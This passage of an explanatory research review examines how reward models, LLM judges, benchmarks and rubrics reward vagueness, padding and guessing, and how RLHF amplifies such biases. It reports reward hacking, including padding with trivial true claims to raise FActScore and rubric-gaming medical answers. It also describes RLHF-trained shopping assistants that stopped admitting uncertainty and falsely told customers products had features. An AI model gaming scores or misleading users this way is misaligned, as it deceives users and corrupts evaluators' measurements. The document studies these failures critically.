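The researchers also calculated the correlation between each feature and being chosen. The average was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The reward model tended to choose the version with more of a feature, while people tended slightly towards the version with less. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but that comparison ignores this difference in direction. The averages also combine lists, which people liked, with jargon, which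 they didn't.

The LLM judges also favoured vague answers more than people did, and they disagreed most with the human majority on vagueness and length. They chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did.

The result for length complicates the evidence that people reward padding. In Chatbot Arena, the longer answer wins about 57% of the time, but here people chose the lengthened version in only a third of pairs. One likely reason is that longer answers in Chatbot Arena often contain more information, whereas here GPT-4o was told to lengthen answers and change nothing else. The raters also saw both versions together and had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them read more carefully than casual voters do.

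### Who rated the vague answers

For each feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 raters in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies. All were fluent in English and had passed Prolific's test for AI tasks. Each could judge up to three pairs.

Many of the vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers rated those answers themselves. This made sense in one respect, because an NLP researcher can tell whether a technical detail is informative or just sounds impressive. The three also agreed far more often than the Prolific raters did. Only 14 of the Prolific raters' 89 verdicts on length (16%) were unanimous, whereas three people choosing between two answers at random would be unanimous about a quarter of the time. The option to declare a tie makes unanimity rarer, but the human majority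 is still a noisy standard for length. Some of the reward models' apparent errors there may be noise in the human votes.

The high agreement on vagueness could reflect the researchers' shared expectations as well as their expertise. They had designed the rewriting prompts and regarded a preference for vague answers as a flaw, and they could probably recognise most of the vague versions even without labels.

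Ordinary users might also make different choices from the three researchers. Someone who can't judge the technical details might prefer a broad overview. If so, the reward models would be closer to typical users than to the researchers. The disagreement rate above 50% is strong evidence that reward models differ from experts who dislike vagueness, but weaker evidence that they differ from people in general.

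### Vagueness, breadth and lists

The two versions of an answer could differ in more than vagueness. In the researchers' published example, the question is how the NLP community has studied clarification questions, which a system asks when a request is ambiguous. The specific answer is in prose and describes a shift to models such as BERT. The vague answer uses the word "multifaceted" for the topic, followed by eight short headings, including "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". Most of the human evaluators preferred the specific answer, but the preference model chose the vague one.

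If many vague answers had headings like these, reward models may have been responding partly to the format. The models preferred structured answers in 89.5% of the pairs that tested structure, so even a few extra headings could affect which answer they prefer.

The double rewrite might not remove this problem. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *RATE*, assume that the side effects of rewriting are equally likely whichever way the model rewrites the answer. That is reasonable for corrected typos but doubtful for headings, because a model is more likely to use them when asked for a wide overview than when asked for depth on one point.

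The answers also differ in breadth. A question about how a community has studied something calls for a survey, so an evaluator could reasonably mark down an answer that concentrates on one aspect. An evaluator that prefers the vaguer answer might be rewarding its wider coverage rather than its lack of detail.

The specific version could also contain new errors. GPT-4o wrote it from the vague version, which had lost much of the original detail, so it had to fill in some details from its training. Raters chose the answer they preferred and did not have to check every claim. A cleaner experiment would keep the topics and format the same in both versions and remove only the details from one.

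### Are vague claims harder to penalise?

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn to favor vague answers because vague statements are harder to prove wrong. An answer loses credit if a rater catches a false date, but a statement such as "this field has many applications" is almost impossible to fault. Vague answers might therefore lose fewer comparisons in the training data.

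Suppose an answer makes four specific claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and a rater notices half of all errors. The rater will find at least one error in about 19% of such answers (1 − 0.95⁴), and almost none in vague ones. Specific answers could still score higher overall, because raters may also give credit for useful details and will find no errors in the other 81%. Vague answers would score higher on average only if the penalty for a detected error is large compared with the credit for detail.

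Vague answers may not beat specific ones. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found, so specific claims may often go unpenalized even if they are false. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, found an apparently opposite bias in LLM judges, which they call concreteness bias. The judges gave too much credit to answers with numbers, technical terms or citations of authorities, even when those answers were wrong.

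The two biases are compatible if evaluators reward signs of quality without checking the quality itself. Numbers and citations can make a wrong answer look expert, and a long list of topics can make a shallow one look thorough. Bharadwaj and colleagues' prompt asked for answers that sound comprehensive, so their experiment might have measured the effect of looking thorough more than any advantage of being hard to refute.

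To separate the explanations, researchers could take fact-checked specific answers, some correct and some not, and write a vague version of each that covers the same topics. If vague answers win because they are hard to refute, they should win mostly against specific answers with errors that the evaluator can detect. If evaluators just like a vague style, vague answers should win about equally often against correct and incorrect ones. To test the claim about training, researchers could correct every factual error in a set of preference data, collect new votes and train a second reward model on them. If the falsifiability explanation is right, the second model should give vague answers less of an advantage than the first did.

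### What the training data could teach

To look for the source of the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 answer pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can learn from such imbalances to rely too heavily on a feature as a sign of quality.

This account explains the results for structure better than those for vagueness. The correlation between vagueness and being chosen was about the same in the training sample as in the human votes on the matched pairs, where raters favoured specific answers. The training sample therefore doesn't seem to reward vagueness directly.

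However, the measurement has a flaw. GPT-4o classified which training answers were vague, and its prompt labelled one answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". These labels could have made GPT-4o more likely to classify the rejected answer as vague. If so, the true correlation between vagueness and being chosen would be higher than the measured one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices in the training data as human, but most of them weren't. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list who or what labelled each part of the collection:

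| Labelled by | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

The four reward models were trained on a revised version, so the exact shares may differ. But a preference for vagueness could have come from ArmoRM rather than from human raters. If so, the falsifiability explanation would also need to apply to ArmoRM's training. The subject matter may also be important, since about half of the pairs ArmoRM labelled are maths problems and another 14% involve code. A vague overview is rarely a good answer to either, so the models can learn little about vague explanations from these pairs.

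Park and colleagues designed the pairs that GPT-4 labelled to correct biases in evaluators. In 3,062 of them, the bad answer is a detailed GPT-4 response to a similar but different question, and the good answer comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset. A reward model should learn from these pairs to check whether an answer is relevant, but it might instead learn to penalize a concrete style, which would favour vague answers. Some of the other pairs could have the opposite effect, since their bad answers leave out something necessary. Researchers could test for these effects by training one reward model with these pairs and another without them.

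The Skywork data probably isn't the whole explanation, because the LLM judges also leaned towards vague answers, and their developers do not publish the preference data they use. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find which features a preference dataset rewards without naming those features in advance. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's internal representation of a text into many distinct features. The method might show whether the chosen answers in Skywork tend to be broader, have more headings or contain less detail.

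### Why "I'm not sure" can lose when vagueness wins

Automated evaluators penalise "I'm not sure" but reward answers that commit to very little, which may seem odd. Fein and colleagues found that reward models even scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. If those models were simply penalising a lack of commitment, we would expect similar models to penalise vague answers too.

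A vague answer can sound completely confident. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" expresses no doubt, but it gives the reader almost no information. "I'm not sure, but I think exercise reduces visceral fat" is hedged, yet it makes a much more specific claim that the reader can check. An evaluator that rewards confident wording and broad coverage would prefer the first answer.

Another bias that Park and colleagues identified fits this explanation. When a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text, a good answer would ask for the text or admit uncertainty, while a weak model may invent a summary. Park and colleagues found that LLM judges tended to prefer the invented summary, which, unlike the honest answer, looks like a complete response to the request.

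No experiment has tested the penalty for hedging and the preference for vagueness on the same answers. The closest link is GPT-4o, which rejected many correct answers with hedges in EMBER and was one of the three judges that, as a group, favoured vague answers. The two lines of research used different reward models, although some came from the same Skywork family. A direct test would give one evaluator a specific answer, the same answer preceded by "I'm not sure, but", and a vague answer of the same length.

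If both effects hold for the same evaluator, a model that is unsure of an answer may score better by being vague. A specific claim might be wrong, and admitting doubt would lower the score, but a confident generality avoids both problems. This would be bad for users, who could check a specific claim marked as uncertain but can do little with a generality.

The incentive to be vague probably depends on the question. If the question is "In what year did the Suez Canal open?", a vague answer leaves out the year, and a judge with a reference answer should easily notice. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on research questions, many of which have no single short answer, so a general overview can still appear to answer them.

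### What this means for "one could argue"

These results can't show whether evaluators reward phrases like "one could argue". The prompt for vague answers specified broad, general statements and did not mention hedges, and the published example contains no such phrase.

Vague phrasing might help or hurt an answer's rating. "One could argue that clarification questions improve dialogue systems" is hard to refute because it claims only that someone could make the argument, and evaluators may favour it for that reason. But the phrase also visibly softens the claim, as "I'm not sure" does, and evaluators may penalise the softening. A penalty seems more likely for short factual answers, given how strongly some evaluators penalise other hedges. For opinions and contested questions, the evidence gives little basis for a guess.

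An experiment could separate the two effects by adding "one could argue" to both specific and vague answers. It would also need control versions with a neutral phrase of the same length. If the phrase helps because it makes claims harder to refute, it should help specific answers more than vague ones, which are already hard to refute.

### How far the results apply

With only 100 pairs, a single evaluator's 61% preference would be barely distinguishable from no preference. The average covers four reward models, but they all trained on the same data and scored the same pairs, so it is less reliable than four independent results. The evidence that reward models favor vague answers more than the expert raters do is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favor them over specific ones.

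All the questions were in English, and the evaluators saw one answer to each rather than a conversation. In a longer exchange, a user could ask for details and quickly find out whether the model had any. GPT-4o also made the answers vague on request, and models' unprompted vagueness may be less obvious.

The evaluators are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones might resist vagueness better, but recent work has concentrated on other biases. Fein and colleagues tested length, sycophancy and overconfidence, among other biases, and *BiasReducer* (2026) covers length, unnecessary detail, formatting and sycophancy. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the vagueness result.

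*BiasReducer* built a test from real Chatbot Arena votes by selecting pairs in which people voted against the longer or more heavily formatted answer. A similar test for vagueness could use pairs in which users chose a specific answer over a vague one, so it wouldn't need synthetic rewrites. It would show whether newer evaluators agree with ordinary users in those cases, but not whether vagueness caused any disagreement.

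## Do answer keys and checklists prevent the problem?

Answer keys and checklists prevent only part of the problem. A grader given the correct answer can ignore hedges and padding, and the best-known grading instructions require this. But most of the popular tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score and can't lower it. Scores based on the share of claims that are true rise when a model adds trivial true ones, and an answer can score high on a checklist by mentioning many useful things even if it misses the most important one.

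### Hedges and the answer key

An answer key doesn't settle how to score a noncommittal answer. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. "No comment" and "I don't know" therefore count as truthful even when the model knows the answer, and a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. A vague answer such as "The Suez Canal opened a long time ago" also counts as truthful. The researchers wanted informative answers as well, so they scored informativeness separately.

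Later tests use three grades instead. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. A ChatGPT model compares each answer with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up the questions, kept 1,000 of them and revised the grader's instructions. Both sets of instructions explain the grades with sample answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children.

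| Sample answer | Grade in 2024 | Grade in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both names right, but "I'm not sure and would have to double check" | Correct | Correct |
| A wrong name after "It may be the case that" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Three possible pairs of names, one of them right | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| One name right, unsure of the other | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

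Under these rules, hedging a definite answer does not change its grade, even when the hedge is as noncommittal as "most people would say", which opens the first sample answer. The 2025 change requires an answer with several candidates to settle on one, so a model can no longer earn credit just by listing guesses.

Padding can still confuse a grader that has the answer key. Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each answer ten times, then read the answers whose verdicts varied most. One correctly named a governor of Assam but added the dates of his whole term, which ran a year past the period in the question. Others were soft refusals, such as a paragraph about a television character's "very long" career that never gave the number of years. Under the revised instructions, the grader should ignore everything except the direct answer, unless the rest contradicts the key.

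These rules may explain some of the disagreement among judges that have a reference answer. Two of the judges in EMBER rejected many correct answers with hedges, whereas GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly all such answers in Datta and Baitalik's test. Wei and colleagues read 300 of SimpleQA's graded answers and disagreed with the grader on only two, but they did no formal study and don't report how many of the 300 had hedges.

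Researchers who shorten the instructions can lose this protection. *Cortex* (2026) uses a brief version in which an answer counts as not attempted if it "says it does not know" or is too vague to make a factual claim. This version has no rule for an answer like "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1869", which a judge could plausibly count as attempted or not attempted.

### Why guessing pays

Ignoring hedges is fair to a model that hedges a correct answer, but it doesn't reward admitting doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests even penalize it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever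 the answer has any chance of being correct, as in an exam without penalties for wrong answers.

A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, so the model does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test choose a confidence threshold t, set the penalty at t / (1 − t), and state both in the question. The expected score of a guess with probability p of being right is then

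p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10 with a rubric. They argue that even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

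SimpleQA separates abstentions from errors, but its headline number still encourages guessing. That number is an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Here c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number not attempted. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing always raises the expected score when a model is more than 50% sure, but the threshold is often much lower. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if the guess is right, 2 to the numerator, so it raises the expected score whenever p, the probability that the guess is right, is above F / 2. For a model with an F-score of 50%, guessing therefore raises the expected score even when the model is only 30% sure.

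The choice of scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. The table uses figures from Haas and colleagues, and the scores in its last column subtract one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Points per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | +11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 | +7.2 |
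| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | +2.9 |

GPT-4o beats Claude Opus 4 on the F-score but falls far behind once errors are penalized. This comparison isn't entirely fair to GPT-4o, which might have abstained more often if the prompt had mentioned a penalty. That is why Kalai and colleagues want the question itself to state the threshold.

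The penalty rewards a model for abstaining but not for hedging. A model that is 30% sure could also write "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1869". Under SimpleQA's rules, this gets the same grade as the plain answer, so with a penalty of 1 the model's expected score is still −0.4. To reward the hedge, a grader would have to score a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one, as in the ranking that Fein and colleagues proposed for reward models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are incomplete and that models can also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions.

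### Adding trivial truths

A single answer key doesn't work for a biography or an explanation, which may contain dozens of claims. A common method, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 as FActScore, splits the answer into small claims and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. The score, called factual precision, is the share of claims that the source supports.

Padding can raise this share without correcting any errors. Suppose an answer about the Suez Canal makes ten claims, six of them true.

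| Answer | True claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Ten trivial truths added ("The Suez Canal exists") | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| One true claim reworded 30 times | 36 | 4 | 90% |

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that padding an answer with trivial or repeated claims can raise real scores. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2, to write biographies padded in these ways. They also developed a filter, CORE, that removes such claims before the check.

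| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's empty biographies scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2 (35.4%), probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

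CORE first weights each claim by how informative it is. The user supplies a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "X is a person" and "X exists", and a model estimates the probability of the claim given those statements. The weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets about 4.6. CORE discards claims that follow directly from the list. It then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. For example, "the canal opened in 1869" implies "the canal opened in the nineteenth century", so only one of the two can count, and the first has the higher weight because it is more informative.

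Jiang and colleagues also made about half of the true claims in some biographies false and then added filler. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones on FActScore, but they never did with CORE. The CORE filter depends on how well other models judge whether one claim implies another, and the researchers don't claim that it stops every trick. It also lowered the score for ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%, even though trivial claims had hardly raised the score on those questions.

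### True but irrelevant claims

An irrelevant fact, such as the opening date of the Panama Canal in an answer about Suez, can still pass a test for triviality, so CORE can include a relevance check. More recent work offers other remedies. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes measures that account for the importance of claims, and describes another metric, VeriFact, that compares an answer with a reference set of facts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) penalizes the splitting step for producing trivial claims such as "1998 exists".

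Measures of completeness don't help if they only count true claims, because filler then raises completeness as well as precision. SAFE, a 2024 metric, gives full marks for completeness once an answer contains a chosen number of supported facts. If that number is 20, the original Suez answer scores 6 out of 20, and adding ten trivial truths raises that to 16.

The same weakness appears in scores that developers use as training rewards. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds three terms: precision, a detail term that grows with the number of true claims, and a bonus if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer. True filler raises the first two terms, so only losing the bonus can discourage it.

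This is still a problem in current work. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) found "filler claims", which are true but irrelevant, in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that produces them. For one training method, the reward rose with the number of filler claims because it weighted factuality more heavily than relevance. The paper therefore also reports scores that exclude irrelevant claims.

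Another option is to stop rewarding each true claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes an all-or-nothing reward that penalises an answer for any factual error, so extra claims add risk without any gain. But that reward probably favours answers that say very little, the same problem TruthfulQA had with "No comment".

### Checklists and broad answers

For questions without a single right answer, many developers now use a **rubric**, a checklist of criteria that a language model marks as met or not met. HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, has rubrics written by physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth positive or negative points. An answer's score is usually calculated by adding up the points for the criteria it meets and dividing by the total positive points available.

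Most criteria describe something an answer should include. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-generated search summaries, and about 70% of the 41,180 criteria described content to show, while 30% described content to avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a greater imbalance in another collection, where 90.2% of the points were for including something and only 8.6% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. They suggest this is because one can list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it could be bloated, misleading or subtly false.

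Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to score well on such rubrics, then had three leading models compare its medical answers with those of the untrained original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

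This is good evidence that the rubrics missed something that otherwise influenced the judges, but it doesn't prove that the imbalance in the criteria was the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. All the judges were language models, so the result doesn't show which answers patients or doctors would prefer.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the scoring more directly by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how each edit changed the rubric score. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about 1 point, so smaller changes could be noise. Naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points. An answer that lost its main recommendation but named one such item could therefore score higher than the original.

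Naming only a topic lowered the score by 0.4 points in this test, so vagueness did not help. A less careful grader can still accept vague answers. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the grader used for training had awarded a point that all three stronger judges rejected. In 21% of them, the answer was on the right broad topic but didn't make the specific claim required. GPT-4o-mini awarded about seven times as many unsupported points as a stronger grader did.

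Rubrics can also reward empty hedges. Some criteria require a safety warning, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that a model can meet them by adding a standard disclaimer.

Broad coverage isn't always a fault. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric both preferred the rubric-trained model for writing and dialogue, though they preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Leaving an idea out of an essay is rarely as serious as leaving out an instruction to call an ambulance.

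### Do penalties for verbosity help?

Adding a negative criterion for verbosity may not prevent padding, because a long answer can make up the lost points on other criteria. Suppose a rubric for a question about a baby's fever has five criteria worth one point each, and deducts one point for verbosity. One criterion requires the signs that call for emergency care, and the others require advice on fluids, clothing, taking a temperature and arranging a follow-up. A short answer that gives only the emergency signs scores 1, while a long answer that omits them but covers everything else scores 3 after the deduction.

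*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result. After training on summed rubrics, a model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Across the medical questions, its coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers were four times as long as before training, but cutting them by 42% left appropriateness about the same, so length wasn't the main fault.

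The researchers had more success when they changed how points were added up. They grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. They also gave each group a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that canceled the group's points whatever else the answer contained. In the editing test, recommending a needless high-risk procedure did not lower the score under the summed rubric, but lowered it by 5.8 points under the new one.

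A model trained with the new rubrics scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, compared with 26.0 and 32.1 for one trained with the original rubrics. Its appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the full method recovered 38%. This rough comparison suggests that the failure clauses added little to the benefit of grouping. Because the clauses covered many kinds of failure, the result doesn't isolate the effect of penalising verbosity or vagueness.

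Some newer health tests penalise verbosity more directly. The rubric in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives its lowest mark for conversational quality to answers that are consistently uninformative, so wordy that they obscure key information, or so brief that they seem dismissive. HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench, subtracts points for length. *MDIA* (2026), a paper by the developers of one medical system, reports that above 5,000 characters this penalty outweighed the extra rubric points that longer answers earned. Below that, longer answers could still do well. The average rubric score was 0.71 for answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters, 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000 and 0.47 for those under 2,000.

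The developers then told their system to cut filler but keep content such as drug doses and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the overall score rose from 0.617 to 0.627. The length penalty therefore kept padding from raising this system's score, but a gain of 0.01 for removing more than a third of the text is a weak incentive to be brief.

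## Does training on these ratings make models hedge and pad?

In experiments, training on ratings has made small models pad their answers. The effect on hedging depends on the kind of hedge. After training, shopping assistants in one experiment almost stopped saying that a fact was unknown but used noncommittal phrases more often. It is harder to tell how much of the wordiness and hedging in commercial models comes from such training, because a developer's instructions or a model's real uncertainty can produce the same wording.

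### How a small bias grows

If RLHF did nothing but raise the average reward-model score, the language model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average score − beta × drift

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Beta sets how heavily training penalizes drift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a large beta keeps the model close to the starting model, while a small one lets it pursue the reward more aggressively.

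This problem has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026) credits to a 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. For every possible answer,

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / beta)

The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1, which doesn't change the odds between two kinds of answer. Those odds therefore depend only on how common each kind was at the start and on the difference in their scores.

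Suppose a model pads 20% of its answers and the reward model adds 0.4 points for padding, so that a padded answer beats a plain one only about 60% of the time. If beta is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a padded answer by exp(0.4 / 0.1), or about 55. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 14, so the trained model pads about 93% of its answers.

The drift penalty does little to stop this because the starting model already pads fairly often. Raising the padding rate from 20% to 93% adds about 0.29 points to the average score and incurs a penalty of about 0.13 points. The table shows how the result changes with beta.

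| Beta | Odds of padding multiplied by | Padded answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.12 | 28 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 93% |
| 0.04 | 22,000 | more than 99.9% |

The example assumes that padding adds 0.4 points to every answer and that padded and plain answers otherwise score alike. If padding also made answers less relevant and that lowered their scores by 0.4 points, training would not change the odds of padding. The example also assumes that training reaches the exact solution, but *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many of the algorithms in use only approximate this objective. Developers may also rescale the scores, so a beta of 0.1 can restrain training weakly in one project and strongly in another.

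Under the same formula, training can also remove hedges. The human preference data from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues implied that a hedge lowers an answer's score by about 0.18 points. If a model hedges 20% of its answers and beta is 0.1, that small penalty would cut the share to about 4%. But training can't introduce a phrase that the starting model would never use, because the formula multiplies the phrase's starting probability, which is zero.

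Repeated training makes the effect larger. Developers sometimes train in rounds and measure drift in each round from the model produced by the previous one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds have the same effect as one round with beta divided by k. Two rounds in the padding example would multiply the odds by about 3,000. In that paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar reward-model scores, but repeated rounds produced answers of higher true quality than a lower beta did.

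### Length in early RLHF

An early study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found that most of the gain from RLHF could come from longer answers. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply.

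Answers grew longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared scores before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group couldn't be due to a general shift towards longer answers.

| Dataset | Average length before (tokens) | Average length after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
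|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

Length probably mattered less for Stack because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length. Singhal and colleagues used a beta of 0.04 for these runs. Tripling it to 0.12 kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens but hardly changed the length of the others.

The researchers then replaced the reward model, which was trained on preferences, with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a longer target length. The formula worked about as well. LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% with the ordinary reward models.

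The judges didn't prefer just any long answer. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the untrained model, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than the length-trained model's. They suspect that the drift penalty kept the trained model from simply repeating itself, so it had to add description. If so, some of the extra text was useful. Sorting by length can't separate padding from useful detail, so the 98% of the WebGPT gain that came with length may include both.

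### Shopping assistants that stop admitting doubt

*Machine Bullshit*, by Liang and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on hedging. "Bullshit" here is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to the truth. The paper compares two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF.

The models acted as shopping assistants. In each conversation, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and had three products to choose from. The assistant had a list of eight features for each product, but the list sometimes left a feature unspecified. The customer had to rely on the assistant to learn which products were suitable.

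The feedback used for training came from a language model, not from humans. The same group had trained the models for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. It compared two conversations and chose the one with better service before learning whether the product had the required feature. The researchers collected 10,000 of these choices to train on the shopping task.

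Another language model, o3-mini, then checked the assistants' answers for four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric, a kind of padding, is flowery wording without substance. Weasel words are noncommittal hedges. Paltering means making true statements that mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence.

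After RLHF, all four became more common on the shopping task, on a set of political questions, and on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 assistant roles. Liang and colleagues report the increases as percentages, but they are probably percentage points.

| Kind of language | Shopping | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
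| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

The simulated customers gave the top satisfaction rating of 5 to more than 80% of the trained model's answers, an increase of 48 (again, probably percentage points) over the starting model.

Noncommittal hedges increased, but the models stated uncertainty much less often. When the list didn't specify the feature that the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b acknowledged the gap in 62.3% of answers before training and 9.7% afterwards. The share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Even when the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the share claiming that it had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The results for Llama-2-7b were similar.

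In one example, a customer needs a television with high dynamic range (HDR), but the list doesn't specify whether any of its three televisions has it. Before training, the assistant recommended one television but said it was not certain the set had HDR. After training, it said two of them were "likely" to have HDR and "might" meet the requirement. Both answers are hedged, but the assistant admits only in the first that it doesn't know whether the television has HDR.

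Training didn't seem to make the model much worse at identifying the facts. Liang and colleagues asked it directly whether each product had the feature and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They measured how closely its claims to customers followed these probabilities. The claims followed them much less closely after RLHF, and the researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew.

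After training, paltering and unverified claims hurt customers more than weasel words and empty rhetoric did. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest suitable product. Paltering lowered this score by 0.89 and unverified claims by 0.53, while weasel words and empty rhetoric had no significant effect. Before training, weasel words had lowered it by 0.15. In this setting, the loss of honest admissions probably matters more than the added "might" and "could".

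### How reliable are these results?

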